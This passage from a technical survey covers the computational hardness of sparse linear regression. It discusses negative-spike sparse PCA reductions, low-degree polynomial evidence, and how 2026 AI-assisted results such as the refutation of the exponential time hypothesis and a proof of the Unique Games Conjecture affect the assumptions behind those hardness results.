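The relevant features don't have to be perfectly random. Chandrasekaran and colleagues state that nearly the same analysis works if no set of relevant features has a probability above 2^(−h)/d^(k−1), but the number of samples is multiplied by about d/2ʰ. (Here h measures randomness, not the number of hidden variables.) For a uniformly random set, 2ʰ is proportional to d when k is fixed, so the extra factor doesn't grow with d. The first k − 1 relevant features must still be almost unpredictable.

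The theorem also can't be extended to every feature set by making δ extremely small. Covering every set would require δ to be about 1/dᵏ, and the algorithm, whose running time is polynomial in 1/δ, would then be no faster than exhaustive search. A much weaker dependence on 1/δ would give an efficient algorithm for worst-case sparse regression, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues consider unlikely.

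The assumption that the relevant features are random is plausible when a few genes affect a disease for reasons unrelated to how their activity correlates with that of other genes. It is less plausible when genes matter because they work together, since Kelner and colleagues note that functionally related genes often have highly correlated activity. They also give the example of an investor interested in the difference between two stocks whose prices move almost identically. The investor chooses those stocks because they are correlated, so the random-support theorem doesn't apply, but a method that looks for near-dependencies can still work.

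## Evidence of hardness when any output is allowed

The methods in the previous section can return dense vectors, but each needs an assumption about the features or w*. Buhai and colleagues ask how few samples an efficient learner needs when the rows of X are independent Gaussian draws with a covariance matrix unknown to the learner, w* can be any k-sparse vector, and σ is 1. The learner may return any vector, sparse or dense, whose prediction error on the n samples is at most 0.01. Best subset selection needs about k log(d/k) samples to achieve this, and ordinary least squares needs about d.

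Efficient learners seem to need roughly k² or d samples, whichever is smaller. A reduction shows that an efficient learner with fewer samples would also solve a detection problem that researchers believe to be hard.

### A hidden direction with little variance

The task is to decide which of two distributions produced a table with n rows and d + 1 columns. In the null case, all entries are independent Gaussians with variance 1. In the planted case, the rows have the same distribution except along one hidden direction v, where the variance is τ instead of 1. The vector v has k + 1 non-zero entries, each equal to ±1/√(k + 1). One of them corresponds to the first column, and the positions and signs of the others are random.

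This problem is sparse principal component analysis (PCA) with a negative spike. PCA usually looks for directions in which the data vary unusually much, but here the direction to be found has unusually low variance. Suppose k = 3, τ = 0 and v = (−½, ½, ½, −½, 0, …). The first entry of every row then equals the second plus the third minus the fourth. If the second, third and fourth entries are 0.8, −0.3 and 1.1, the first is −0.6.

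With about k log(d/k) rows and a very small τ, an exhaustive search over sparse directions finds v, because no sparse direction in a null table has such a low sample variance. The obvious fast tests need more rows. Any two columns that v uses have a correlation of only about 1/k, while chance correlations between unrelated columns are around 1/√n, so testing individual correlations doesn't work until n is above k². Computing the direction with the smallest sample variance takes more than d rows, because a table with fewer rows than columns always has directions with zero sample variance.

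Buhai and colleagues assume that no fast test does much better. Under their assumption, every reliable test takes time d^(k^c), for some constant c > 0, when n is far below both d and k^(2−δ), for some small fixed δ > 0.

### From regression to detection

A regression algorithm can test for the hidden direction in three steps:

1. Use the first column as y and the other d columns as X.
2. Run the learner on X and y to get ŵ.
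3. Compute the root mean square of the predictions Xŵ and answer "planted" if it exceeds 0.3.

A prediction error of 0.01 means that Xŵ differs from Xw* by a root mean square of at most 0.1. In the null case, the first column is unrelated to the others, so w* is zero, y is pure noise, and the learner's predictions have a root mean square of at most 0.1. In the planted case with τ = 0, the first column is an exact combination of k others with coefficients of 1 and −1. The true predictions then have a root mean square of at least 0.7, so the learner's predictions have a root mean square of at least 0.6.

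Algebraic methods can sometimes exploit data without noise, so an exact dependence would be a weak basis for a hardness claim. Buhai and colleagues therefore set τ to 1/(k + 2). The other columns then explain about half the variance of the first column, the non-zero coefficients of w* are ½ and −½, and the noise has variance ½. For k = 100, the root mean square is 0.70 for the true predictions and at least 0.60 for the learner's, so the threshold still separates the two cases.

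The test uses only the learner's predictions, so ŵ need not be sparse. It would work even if the learner returned a non-linear predictor. The lattice reductions, by contrast, needed the positions of the non-zero coefficients to recover the answer.

### Making the noise level known

The argument covers only learners that have to work without knowing σ, because the noise variance differs between the two cases. The first column has a variance of about 1 in both, so if X explains half of it in the planted case, the noise variance is ½ there and 1 in the other case.

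To close the loophole, Buhai and colleagues take two tables, one planted and one null, in unknown order. They let y be the sum of the tables' first columns and X the remaining 2d columns. The planted table contributes noise of variance ½ and the null table noise of variance 1, so σ² is 1.5 in either order. They rescale y so that σ = 1, as the learner requires. In the original units, the learner's predictions then differ from the true ones by a root mean square of at most 0.1 · √1.5 < 0.13.

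The planted table's first column is the only part of y that X can help to predict, so Xŵ should be closer to that column than to the other one. The test measures both distances, again as root mean squares:

| | Planted table's first column | Null table's first column |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the true predictions Xw* | at most 0.71 | at least 0.99 |
| Largest possible change from using Xŵ instead | 0.13 | 0.13 |
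| Distance from Xŵ | at most 0.84 | at least 0.86 |

The margin looks thin because 0.99 is a crude bound that holds for every k. For k = 100, the null column is about 1.22 away from Xw* and so at least 1.09 away from Xŵ.

The last step is to show that ordering a pair of tables is as hard as classifying a single one. Suppose a fast algorithm orders pairs correctly except with probability 0.0002. To classify an unknown table, we generate 50 null tables and run the algorithm on the unknown table paired with each of them, once in each order. We answer "planted" only if the algorithm picks the unknown table as the planted one all 100 times. For a planted table, this happens with probability at least 98%. If the unknown table is null, it is one of 51 tables from the same distribution, and at most one of the 51 can be picked in every comparison with the others. By symmetry, the unknown table is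 that one with probability at most 1/51, or just under 2%.

A polynomial-time learner that predicts well from far fewer than min(k², d) samples would therefore contradict the assumption about detection. So would a slower learner, with running time up to d^(k^c) for very small c.

### Why the variance must nearly vanish

Bresler, Park and Persu had already regressed one column on the others in *Sparse PCA from Sparse Linear Regression*. They started from a positive spike, a sparse direction with unusually high variance, and used regression to solve PCA problems that are computationally easy. Their reduction also needs a sparse output, so it says nothing about improper learners. But even with a test that accepts dense outputs, a positive spike would not give a hardness result, as the following figures for k = 100 show:

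| Variance along v | Share of the first column's variance that the others explain | Smallest variance of any unit-length combination of the features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 0.11 |
| 1/102 | 50% | 0.02 |

With a variance of 2, the learner must detect that half a percent of y is predictable, which requires a prediction error below about 1/(2k). Kelner and colleagues point out in *Lasso with Latents* that even best subset selection needs order k² samples for that, so the reduction can't show a gap between slow and fast algorithms. A moderate negative spike has the same problem. The last column of the table shows another obstacle. In the first two rows, no combination of features comes close to cancelling, so the Lasso predicts well from about k log d samples. The explained share stays constant as k grows only if the variance along v is of order 1/k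 or less. Kelner and colleagues call this regime near-critical, because a variance can't fall below zero.

Buhai and colleagues came to the negative spike through the *restricted isometry property*. A design has this property if ‖Xu‖²/n is close to 1 for every k-sparse unit vector u. The Lasso works well on such designs, and a table of independent Gaussian entries has the property once n is large compared with k log d. Certifying that a particular table has it seems to be much harder. A null table with enough rows has the property, while a planted one lacks it because the combination of columns given by v nearly cancels. A fast and reliable certificate would therefore solve the detection problem. A regression algorithm can detect the same failure, since one column of a planted table is nearly a combination of k others.

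Certification, however, appears harder than prediction. Researchers believe that certification takes about k² rows even when the planted variance is a constant such as 0.5, and a known algorithm succeeds with about that many. On the same tables, the Lasso predicts well from about k log d rows. Its guarantee holds with that many rows, but no known efficient method can confirm this from them.

### Errors on new observations

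Kelner and colleagues found the connection between the negative spike and regression independently and at the same time. Their version concerns prediction error on new observations instead of the n samples. They hold back some of the rows, use the rest to regress each column on all the others, and measure how well each regression predicts the held-back rows. In a null table, no column is predictable from the others, so every column's mean squared error on the held-back rows is at least about 1. In a planted table, the regression for a column where v is nonzero has noise of variance at most ½, and a good learner's error is at most 0.6. They classify the table as planted if any column's error is below 0.9.

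This test tries every column, so it can be run without knowing a column that v uses. But it assumes that the learner works at any noise level, which isn't necessary with the paired tables. Buhai and colleagues add that it is often easier to achieve small error on the observed samples than on new ones, so a hardness result for the observed samples covers learners that meet a weaker requirement.

The proof sets aside 1,600 log d rows. For d = 1,000,000 that is about 22,000, which is more than k² when k = 100. The result therefore describes how the required number of samples grows, but does not indicate its exact size.

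Kelner and colleagues derive a similar gap for learning the dependency graph of a set of features. In the planted case, the columns that v uses are all joined to each other, while the null case has no edges. A fast algorithm that recovered such graphs from far fewer than k² samples would therefore solve the detection problem.

### Support for the detection assumption

Nobody has proved that detection is hard for all efficient algorithms, but there are proofs for several large families. The most important family consists of tests that compute a polynomial of the table's entries and decide by its value. The sum of the squared sample correlations, for instance, is essentially a polynomial of degree four. To assess a polynomial, we divide its average on planted tables by its root mean square on null tables. This ratio is 1 for a constant polynomial and much larger for a useful one. Buhai and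 colleagues prove that when n is far below min(d, k^(2−δ)), the largest ratio that any polynomial of degree up to k^δ can achieve tends to 1, so none of these polynomials gives a reliable test.

The proof depends on how much two independently chosen hidden directions overlap. Ignoring the first column, which both always use, two random sets of k columns out of d share k²/d columns on average. Each shared column adds 1/k or −1/k to the inner product, so the mean squared inner product is about 1/d. If the sets share just one column, the squared inner product is 1/k². The bound for polynomials of degree D is a sum of terms of the form

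(C · n · (1/d + j/k²))^j, for j from 1 to D/2,

where C is a constant. The sum vanishes if n is far below d and nD is far below k², which is where the two parts of min(k², d) come from.

This counts as evidence because low-degree polynomials match the best known efficient algorithms in many similar problems. However, the general conjecture behind the method has counterexamples, as Li (2026) notes in *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II*.

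Statistical query algorithms are a second family. They have no access to the table and can only query the average of a function under the distribution. An adversary may alter each answer by about as much as sampling error would with n rows. For example, a query could be how often the first two entries of a row have the same sign. If v uses both columns and k = 100, the answer differs from one half by about 0.003. With n = 10,000, the adversary may change it by 0.005, enough to hide the difference. Buhai and colleagues prove that such algorithms need at least about 2^(k^δ) queries when n is below roughly min(d/k^δ, k^(2−2δ)). They derive this from the low-degree bound, using a general theorem that the two kinds of bound are nearly equivalent, so this result adds little independent support.

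Kelner and colleagues also rule out a natural convex relaxation. It replaces the sparse direction with a weighted mixture of directions, represented by a matrix whose entries' absolute values sum to at most k, and minimises the average sample variance over the mixture. The minimum is close to zero in the planted case. With fewer than about k²/log d rows, and at most d/2, it is exactly zero in the null case, rather than near 1 as one would hope. This is because a table with n rows has many directions with zero sample variance, and an even mixture of all of them satisfies the limit of k.

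The planted clique problem gives less support here. Brennan and Bresler reduce a variant of it to sparse PCA with a negative spike, but only for spikes so weak that the variance along v stays close to 1, whereas regression needs a variance close to zero.

### The size of the gap

Ignoring constants, the bounds for d = 1,000,000 are:

| k | Enough samples with unlimited time, k log(d/k) | Needed by efficient learners on this evidence, min(k², d) | Used by the best known efficient method on the planted data | Used by the best known efficient method on any Gaussian data |
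|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 100 | 1,400 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 920 | 10,000 | 140,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 6,900 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

For k = 100, about 920 samples suffice in principle, the evidence suggests that efficient learners need about 10,000, and ordinary least squares uses about 1,000,000. The evidence therefore accounts for the factor of 11 between the first two figures but not the factor of 100 between the last two. These figures only illustrate growth rates. With δ = 0.1, for example, k^(2−δ) is about 6,300 instead of 10,000.

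For k = 10, the evidence adds nothing to the statistical limit, because k² is below it. For k of about √d or more, the evidence nearly settles the question, because efficient learners then need close to d samples if the detection assumption holds, and ordinary least squares succeeds with about that many. The question remains open when w* has more than a handful of non-zero coefficients but far fewer than √d.

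### Why these data can't show more

The Lasso solves the planted instances with about k² log d samples. The k non-zero coefficients of w* are ½ and −½, so ‖w*‖₁ is k/2, and the slow rate requires a number of samples proportional to ‖w*‖₁² log d. The lower bound is therefore tight for these data up to logarithmic factors. Lowering the variance along v further doesn't make the instances much harder for the Lasso, because the coefficients only grow to 1 and −1 at τ = 0. The rescaled Lasso of Kelner and colleagues works with the same number of samples on a broader class, in which up to about k² hidden variables cause the correlations.

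Kelner and colleagues compare this problem with sparse parity with noise, which helps explain why k² samples are enough. In sparse parity with noise, the sum of k hidden bits is usually even, but any k − 1 of them look completely random. Researchers believe that finding the k bits takes time of about d raised to a multiple of k, even with plentiful data. A dependence among Gaussian columns is easier to detect, because pairwise covariances determine their whole distribution. Every pair of columns on which v is nonzero has a correlation of about 1/k, which becomes detectable at around k² log d samples.

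The hardness also depends on the learner not knowing the covariance matrix. A learner that knew it could compute v from the matrix, replace the features with a single combination of them, and estimate one coefficient from a few samples. A large set of rows without outcomes would also reveal v. The k² bound would therefore not apply to the number of patients of known age in a gene study that also had many tissue samples from people of unknown age.

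An unknown covariance matrix seems to cause a similar barrier in a related problem. Xie and Huang (2026), in *Linear Functional Testing with General Loadings in Sparse Regression*, study tests of whether a given weighted sum of the coefficients has a particular value. Their features are well conditioned, so the Lasso predicts well, but they find low-degree evidence that the best fast tests lose power once n falls below about k². This loss disappears when the covariance matrix is known and diagonal. *Efficient reductions from a Gaussian source with applications to statistical-computational tradeoffs* (2025) gives a reduction for sparse phase retrieval, where the outcomes don't reveal the sign of the linear predictor. There too, about k log d samples suffice in principle and fast algorithms need about k², though the proof requires k to be far below n^(1/6).

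Neither result changes the bounds for prediction, and neither does the condition-number barrier that Lin and colleagues proved in August 2026, because it concerns sparse outputs. To raise the lower bound above k², someone would have to find data on which the Lasso fails with k² log d samples. On such data, if the features and the predictions of w* have mean square at most 1, ‖w*‖₁ must be much larger than k. That requires sparse combinations that cancel far more closely than v does, with γ² well below 1/k.

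The cancellations must be ones that rescaling can't repair, unlike those in the example of the two thermometers, and the relevant features can't be random. Kelner and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no conjecture about which covariance matrices would make the problem harder, and in November 2025 Chandrasekaran and colleagues still knew of no widely accepted candidate.

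## How secure the assumptions behind the hardness results are

No one can yet prove unconditionally that a problem in NP is hard for every efficient algorithm, so each hardness result depends on an assumption. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems refuted several of these assumptions and proved a conjecture related to another. The main results now stand as follows:

| Result | Outputs it rules out | Assumption | Standing in December 2026 |
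|---|---|---|---|
| Learning three-term formulas (Pitt and Valiant) | Three-term formulas | NP has no fast randomised algorithms | Open, widely believed |
| Finding the best sparse fit (Natarajan) | At most k features | P ≠ NP | Open, widely believed |
| Error that grows like 1/γ² (Zhang and colleagues) | At most k features | NP is not in P/poly | Open, widely believed |
| Fitting with many extra features (Foster, Karloff and Thaler) | Up to k · 2^((log d)^(1−δ)) features | NP has no quasi-polynomial randomised algorithms | Open, widely believed |
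| Online prediction (Foster, Kale and Karloff) | Any predictor that reads few features per round | NP has no fast randomised algorithms | Open, widely believed |
| Condition-number barrier (Lin and colleagues) | Up to C · kκ^(1−c) features | Small-set expansion hypothesis | Apparently still open |
| No faster search than dᵏ (Gupte and Vaikuntanathan) | At most k features | Min-weight k-clique or binary closest vector | False |
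| The same for absolute errors (Gupte and Vaikuntanathan) | At most k features | Strong exponential time hypothesis | False |
| Nearly random designs (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan) | At most k features | Binary bounded distance decoding | No new attack reported |
| About min(k², d) samples (Buhai, Ding and Tiegel; Kelner and colleagues) | Any output | Detecting a negative spike is hard | Unrefuted, but the general conjecture that supports it is false |

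P ≠ NP remains unproven. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics and says he doesn't expect to live to see a proof by human or machine. The other assumptions about NP are somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, but nothing in 2026 weakened the case for them.

### Why P ≠ NP is hard to use against improper learners

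Only the last result in the table covers a learner that can read every feature and return any predictor, and it relies on an assumption much less established than P ≠ NP.

A hardness proof for proper learners can make the answer to an NP-hard problem depend on whether a rule of the required form fits the data. In the three-colouring example, some rule always fits, and the answer depends on whether such a rule can be written with three terms. An improper learner can output any rule, so the proof must make the answer depend on how well the learner predicts. For some instances, the data must therefore prevent every efficient learner from predicting new examples well, which means that the labels must look random. Turning an arbitrary instance of an NP-hard problem into random-looking data would be a step from worst-case to average-case hardness.

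Applebaum, Barak and Xiao proved in 2008 that a large class of reductions can't take this step. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) explain the result in detail in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*. Each of these reductions takes an instance of an NP-hard problem and constructs several sources of labelled examples, all chosen in advance. If a source's labels follow a rule in the class being learned, the learner must return a good predictor for it. Otherwise the learner may return anything. The reduction then solves the instance using only the predictors' outputs.

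If such a reduction existed, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that begins with P and NP, would collapse to its second level. Most researchers believe that each level is larger than the one before. The theorem does not cover reductions that choose each source after seeing the predictors for many earlier ones, but a version of it covers those that use only a constant number of such rounds.

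Before 2025, all hardness proofs for improper learners used cryptographic or average-case assumptions. The cryptographic proofs go back to Kearns and Valiant. In a public-key encryption scheme, anyone can encrypt random bits to produce as many ciphertext-bit pairs as they like. If a short formula can decrypt given the secret key, a learner for short formulas could train on these pairs and predict the bit behind a new ciphertext. This would break the scheme whatever form the predictor took.

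Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz started from random formulas. A random formula with many more constraints than variables almost certainly has no satisfying assignment, but proving this for a particular formula seems hard. They turned each constraint into a labelled example so that a simple rule fits all the examples if the formula has a satisfying assignment, while the labels are essentially noise if the formula is random. A learner's accuracy therefore distinguishes the two cases, much as the size of the predictions does in the regression reduction. Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted the original hardness assumption in 2015, but later work recovered some of the conclusions from a weaker one.

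### Hardness from guessing the labels

Blanc and colleagues obtained the first NP-hardness results for improper learners of this kind by limiting the number of examples. For each Boolean formula φ with n variables, they define a rule that takes a formula and a position i as input. If the input formula is φ and φ is satisfiable, the rule outputs the i-th bit of an encoding of φ's first satisfying assignment. Otherwise it outputs 0. The encoding uses an error-correcting code, so anyone can recover the assignment even if a small fraction of the bits are wrong.

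A learner with unlimited time can learn the rule from a number of examples that doesn't depend on n, because a single example with label 1 reveals φ and exhaustive search then finds the assignment. A fast learner can succeed with a number of examples proportional to n, because it then sees most of the encoded bits and can store them.

Suppose a fast learner needed only m examples, with m much smaller than n. We could use it to test whether φ has a satisfying assignment:

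1. Choose m random positions in the encoding.
2. Go through all 2ᵐ ways to label them, and run the learner on each.
3. Read the encoded bits off each predictor, decode them, and check whether the result satisfies φ.

If φ has a satisfying assignment, one of the labellings is correct. Given that labelling, the learner probably returns a predictor that gets nearly all the bits right, and decoding gives the assignment. If φ has no satisfying assignment, the check in the last step never succeeds. This takes about a million runs when m = 20, and a number of runs polynomial in n when m is of order log n. So unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, no efficient learner can succeed with order log n examples, whatever kind of predictor it returns.

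The 2008 barrier applies to reductions that have to work however many examples the learner draws. The proof avoids it because its reduction only needs to work when the learner draws few. The reduction gives the learner made-up labels that don't come from any rule in the class, and it works because a small batch of these labels sometimes agrees with the right rule by chance. With many more examples, this would almost never happen.

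Pitt and Valiant had observed the converse, that if NP has fast randomised algorithms, then efficient learners can succeed with close to the minimum number of examples on nearly every commonly studied class. Whether NP has such algorithms is therefore equivalent to a question about learning with few examples. Blanc and colleagues also prove a version in which the inputs are uniformly random, so the hardness doesn't require an unusual distribution.

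None of this applies directly to sparse regression. Each rule in the class is a small decision tree that stores the solution to a search problem, while a sparse linear predictor is a weighted sum, and regression outcomes contain noise. The method is also hard to adapt. Guessing the labels takes about 2ᵐ runs, and in sparse regression even a learner with unlimited time needs m to be about k log(d/k). Ignoring constants in the exponent, 2ᵐ is then (d/k)ᵏ, roughly the number of sets of k features. The reduction would take about as long as exhaustive search, so it couldn't show that faster algorithms are impossible.

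### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was the conjecture that 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. In 3-SAT, one has to decide whether an AND of clauses with three entries each has a satisfying assignment, and n is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm, which works for any fixed number of entries per clause, as

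2^(O(n log log n/√(log n)))

times a polynomial in the size of the formula. The strong exponential time hypothesis implies ETH, so it is false too.

The factor that multiplies n in the exponent tends to zero, which ETH rules out, but it shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms and ignoring constants, it is 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for 10^100.

The refutation affects the sharper results of Blanc and colleagues. Under a randomised version of ETH, they had shown that a learner with fewer than δn examples, for some constant δ, needs exponential time. The new algorithm contradicts that assumption. For still larger gaps between fast and slow learners, they assumed that some problems whose solutions can be checked in T steps take randomised time 2^(cT) to solve, for a constant c > 0. Fortnow reports an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that refutes this as well. The new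 algorithm leads to a way of solving all such problems in time

2^(O(T (log log T)³/√(log T))).

The basic result, which rules out fast learners that use on the order of log n examples, still holds because it assumes only that some problems in NP have no fast randomised algorithms.

A result nearly as strong as the sharper one holds under a weaker assumption. In *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds under Almost ETH for Approximating Euclidean k-means*, Karthik and Minzer (2026) assume that 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time 2^(n^(1−γ)) for any fixed γ between 0 and 1. The new algorithm is slower than this when n is large, so it does not refute the assumption. If the assumption also holds for randomised algorithms, then by label guessing a fast learner needs more than about n^(1−γ) examples, for every such γ.

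The results that assume NP is not contained in P/poly, or has no quasi-polynomial algorithms, are unaffected. For a million variables, the new running time is about 2^700,000 by the same rough estimate, while a typical quasi-polynomial time, n^(log₂ n), is about 2^400. Fortnow adds that the algorithm doesn't speed up NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT often adds too many variables.

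### What remains of the case for exhaustive search

The claim that no algorithm beats exhaustive search for sparse regression has lost more of its support. Gupte and Vaikuntanathan used the strong exponential time hypothesis to prove bounds for the sum of absolute errors, for algorithms that can process X in advance, and for squared error with k = 2. These bounds have all lost their basis, and so has an earlier bound by Gupte and Lu for noiseless regression, which used the exponential time hypothesis to show that the exponent of d must grow in proportion to k.

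Their main result assumed that finding the lightest k-clique in a weighted network of d nodes takes time dᵏ. This assumption is also false, although that doesn't follow from the refutation of ETH. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's AI model Claude, that finds the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes in an N-node network in time N^2.9995. Researchers had conjectured that this takes time N³. The paper lists several other hypotheses that the algorithm refutes, and a standard argument shows that it refutes the one about lightest cliques.

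Take k = 6. Treat each linked pair of nodes as a single new node, which gives at most d²/2 of them, and place a copy of every pair in each of four layers. Join two pairs in neighbouring layers if all four links between them exist. The length of this connection is the weight of the link inside the first pair plus the weights of the four links between the pairs. A path from a pair in the first layer to the same pair in the fourth passes through two other pairs, and its length is the total weight of the six-clique that the three pairs form. The shortest such path therefore gives the lightest clique, in time

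(d²)^2.9995 = d^5.999.

The same method works for larger multiples of three. For other values of k, one can search exhaustively over the one or two remaining nodes. The gain is tiny, at less than 1% for d = 10,000 and k = 6, ignoring constants.

Gupte and Vaikuntanathan's second argument started from a closest vector problem in which each of the p basis vectors has coefficient 0 or 1. It relied on the assumption that no algorithm solves this problem in much less than 2^p time, which the shortest-path algorithm also refutes. The basis vectors can be split into three groups, each with 2^(p/3) possible partial sums. Each term in the squared distance to the target involves at most two groups, so finding the closest point is again a shortest-path problem. The algorithm solves it in about 2^(0.9998p) time, provided the numbers in the basis aren't extremely long.

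An older and weaker bound, which ruled out sparse regression faster than d^(k/2), assumed the k-SUM conjecture. This conjecture says that finding k of d numbers that add up to zero takes time d^(k/2), with the exponent rounded up to a whole number. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) refutes the conjecture for every odd k. For k = 3, the fastest known algorithm now has exponent 1.9992 instead of 2, which is still far above k/2 = 1.5. Bill Gasarch suggests 1.5 as the new conjectured exponent, at least until AI produces a faster algorithm (*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

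These refutations remove the reason to believe that the exponent of d in the running time is exactly k, but they do not produce a faster algorithm for sparse regression. The shortest-path method needs a total that splits into terms for pairs of groups. The error of a sparse fit splits this way when the coefficients are fixed in advance, but the best coefficients depend on all k features together. The reductions are also still correct, so a proof that finding the lightest k-clique takes time d^(0.9k), for instance, would give the same bound for sparse regression.

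### Lattice problems

Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's results for nearly random designs use binary bounded distance decoding, a lattice problem closely related to quantum-resistant cryptography. In November 2026, Anthropic reported new findings on such problems, which the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of cryptographers, summarises in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

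The main finding is a quantum algorithm for module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient. Its running time is quasi-polynomial in one measure of the lattice's size, but at the sizes used in current standards it is far slower than older attacks. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. These attacks use the refutation of ETH and take slightly less than exponential time.

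The regression reduction starts from an arbitrary lattice basis, so attacks that exploit this structure don't apply to it. For unstructured lattices, Anthropic found no better quantum or classical attack on the mainstream cryptosystems, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. These findings are encouraging for the regression theorems, but CIRG doesn't discuss binary decoding, which is a different problem from breaking those cryptosystems.

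### Unique games and small-set expansion

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed. In a unique game, each variable takes one of q values, and each constraint links two variables so that each value of either one allows exactly one value of the other. For example, with q = 5, a constraint could be "x minus y leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5". If some assignment satisfies all the constraints, it is easy to find, because choosing one variable's value determines the values of all variables connected to it.

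The conjecture says that for any small ε and δ, there is a q for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from games where no assignment satisfies more than a fraction δ. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the proof as a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the computer-checked version covers the full statement and proves the main older theorems it needs. Hardly anyone understood the proof when it came out. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying the paper was impossible to read without help from AI.

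The condition-number barrier for sparse regression assumes the small-set expansion hypothesis, which implies the Unique Games Conjecture but is not known to follow from it. None of the main hardness results for sparse regression assumes the Unique Games Conjecture itself.

Unique games are related to small-set expansion through a network that has one node for each combination of a variable and a value, with a link between two nodes if a constraint allows them together. If each variable has q possible values, an assignment picks one node per variable, which is a fraction 1/q of all the nodes. If the assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints, few links lead out of this set, so it is a small set with low expansion. But the network can contain other such sets. If a fraction 1/q of the variables share few constraints with the rest, all the nodes for those variables form a set of the same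 size with low expansion, even if no assignment satisfies many constraints. An algorithm for unique games therefore doesn't have to solve small-set expansion, and a proof that unique games are hard doesn't settle whether small-set expansion is hard.

The small-set expansion hypothesis would have been false if the Unique Games Conjecture had been false. The proof of the conjecture rules out that possibility, but the hypothesis itself still seems to be unproven. *Two $(2+\epsilon)$-Approximation Algorithms for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction* (2026) and *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), both from November, still assume it, the first in nearly the same form as Lin and colleagues do.

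The *OpenAI Math Collection* also includes direct NP-hardness proofs for Max-Cut and vertex cover, two problems whose exact approximation limits had depended on the Unique Games Conjecture. The condition-number barrier could conceivably also be proved without relying on small-set expansion.

### How far to trust low-degree evidence

The main support for the k² lower bound for improper learners is Buhai, Ding and Tiegel's proof that no polynomial of degree up to k^δ detects the negative spike. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that if no polynomial of degree D can distinguish planted from null data, then no algorithm with running time up to roughly n^D can either, where n is the size of the data. The conjecture applies only when the data contain some noise, the entries are independent in the null case, and the planted distribution stays the same when the rows and columns are relabelled.

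The noise condition is there because algebraic methods can exploit exact relations. One example is a system of random linear equations in which all quantities are 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 counts as 0. The task is to tell whether the right-hand sides are random or were computed from a hidden solution. Low-degree polynomials can't do this, but Gaussian elimination does it quickly. Gaussian elimination stops working once a small share of the equations contain errors.

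Lattice methods are also powerful but sensitive to noise. If the variance along the hidden direction is exactly zero, the first entry of every planted row is an exact combination of k others. A lattice algorithm can find this combination from a single row if the entries are given to about d² binary digits, even though the low-degree bound suggests that about min(k², d) rows are necessary. At the variance that the regression reduction uses, the first entry typically differs from the combination by about 1, so the extra digits don't help.

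The general conjecture is nevertheless false, even with added noise. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample that meets all of Hopkins's conditions. It hides the values of a random polynomial over a finite set of numbers. If the polynomial has degree below D, any D of its values are independent and uniformly random, so a test that combines only D entries at a time detects nothing. An algorithm for correcting errors in transmitted data can still recover the polynomial from many values, even if most of them are wrong. For networks of n nodes, tests based on polynomials of degree up to nearly n fail, while this algorithm takes time n^(O(log n)).

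That running time is slightly more than polynomial, which left a weaker form of the conjecture open. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) refuted that weaker form. The construction uses polynomials in several variables, and the test computes the rank of a table derived from the data, in time proportional to the size of the input. The construction also extends to Gaussian data with Gaussian noise.

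The 2025 counterexample already has a polynomial-time test for rectangular tables like those in regression, where rows and columns play different roles. In another example from the same paper, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix distinguishes the two cases even though low-degree polynomials can't. This is more troubling than a hidden code, because the largest eigenvalue is one of the first things a statistician would try. But the null data in that example have dependent entries, whereas the null data in the regression reduction have independent entries.

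None of these counterexamples gives a fast test for the negative spike. They depend on codes or specially designed eigenvalues, whereas the planted tables in the regression reduction contain only a random sparse direction and Gaussian noise. The low-degree prediction for these tables also matches the Lasso's performance up to logarithmic factors. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues still accept the failure of low-degree polynomials as evidence of hardness, though not as the basis for a general theory.

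The counterexamples weaken the inference from a polynomial's degree to a running time. Buhai, Ding and Tiegel assume that detection takes time d^(k^c), far more than polynomial, and the bound on polynomials of degree up to k^δ suggests a time of that form. In the 2025 counterexample, the same reasoning would have predicted a nearly exponential running time for a problem that takes only n^(O(log n)). The claim that no polynomial-time learner can succeed with far fewer than min(k², d) samples needs a much weaker assumption, and it would still hold if detection took, say, time d^(log d).

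## Methods that must return a sparse linear model

An improper learner can predict well on data where every fast proper learner fails. Someone who needs a sparse model might therefore fit a good dense predictor v, then compress it to k features by searching for the k-sparse vector u whose predictions are closest to those of v.

If the second step finds the best u, compression multiplies the prediction error by at most four. Since w* is k-sparse, Xu is at least as close to Xv as Xw* is. By the triangle inequality, the distance from Xu to Xw* is then at most twice the distance from Xv to Xw*, and squaring the distances gives the factor of four.

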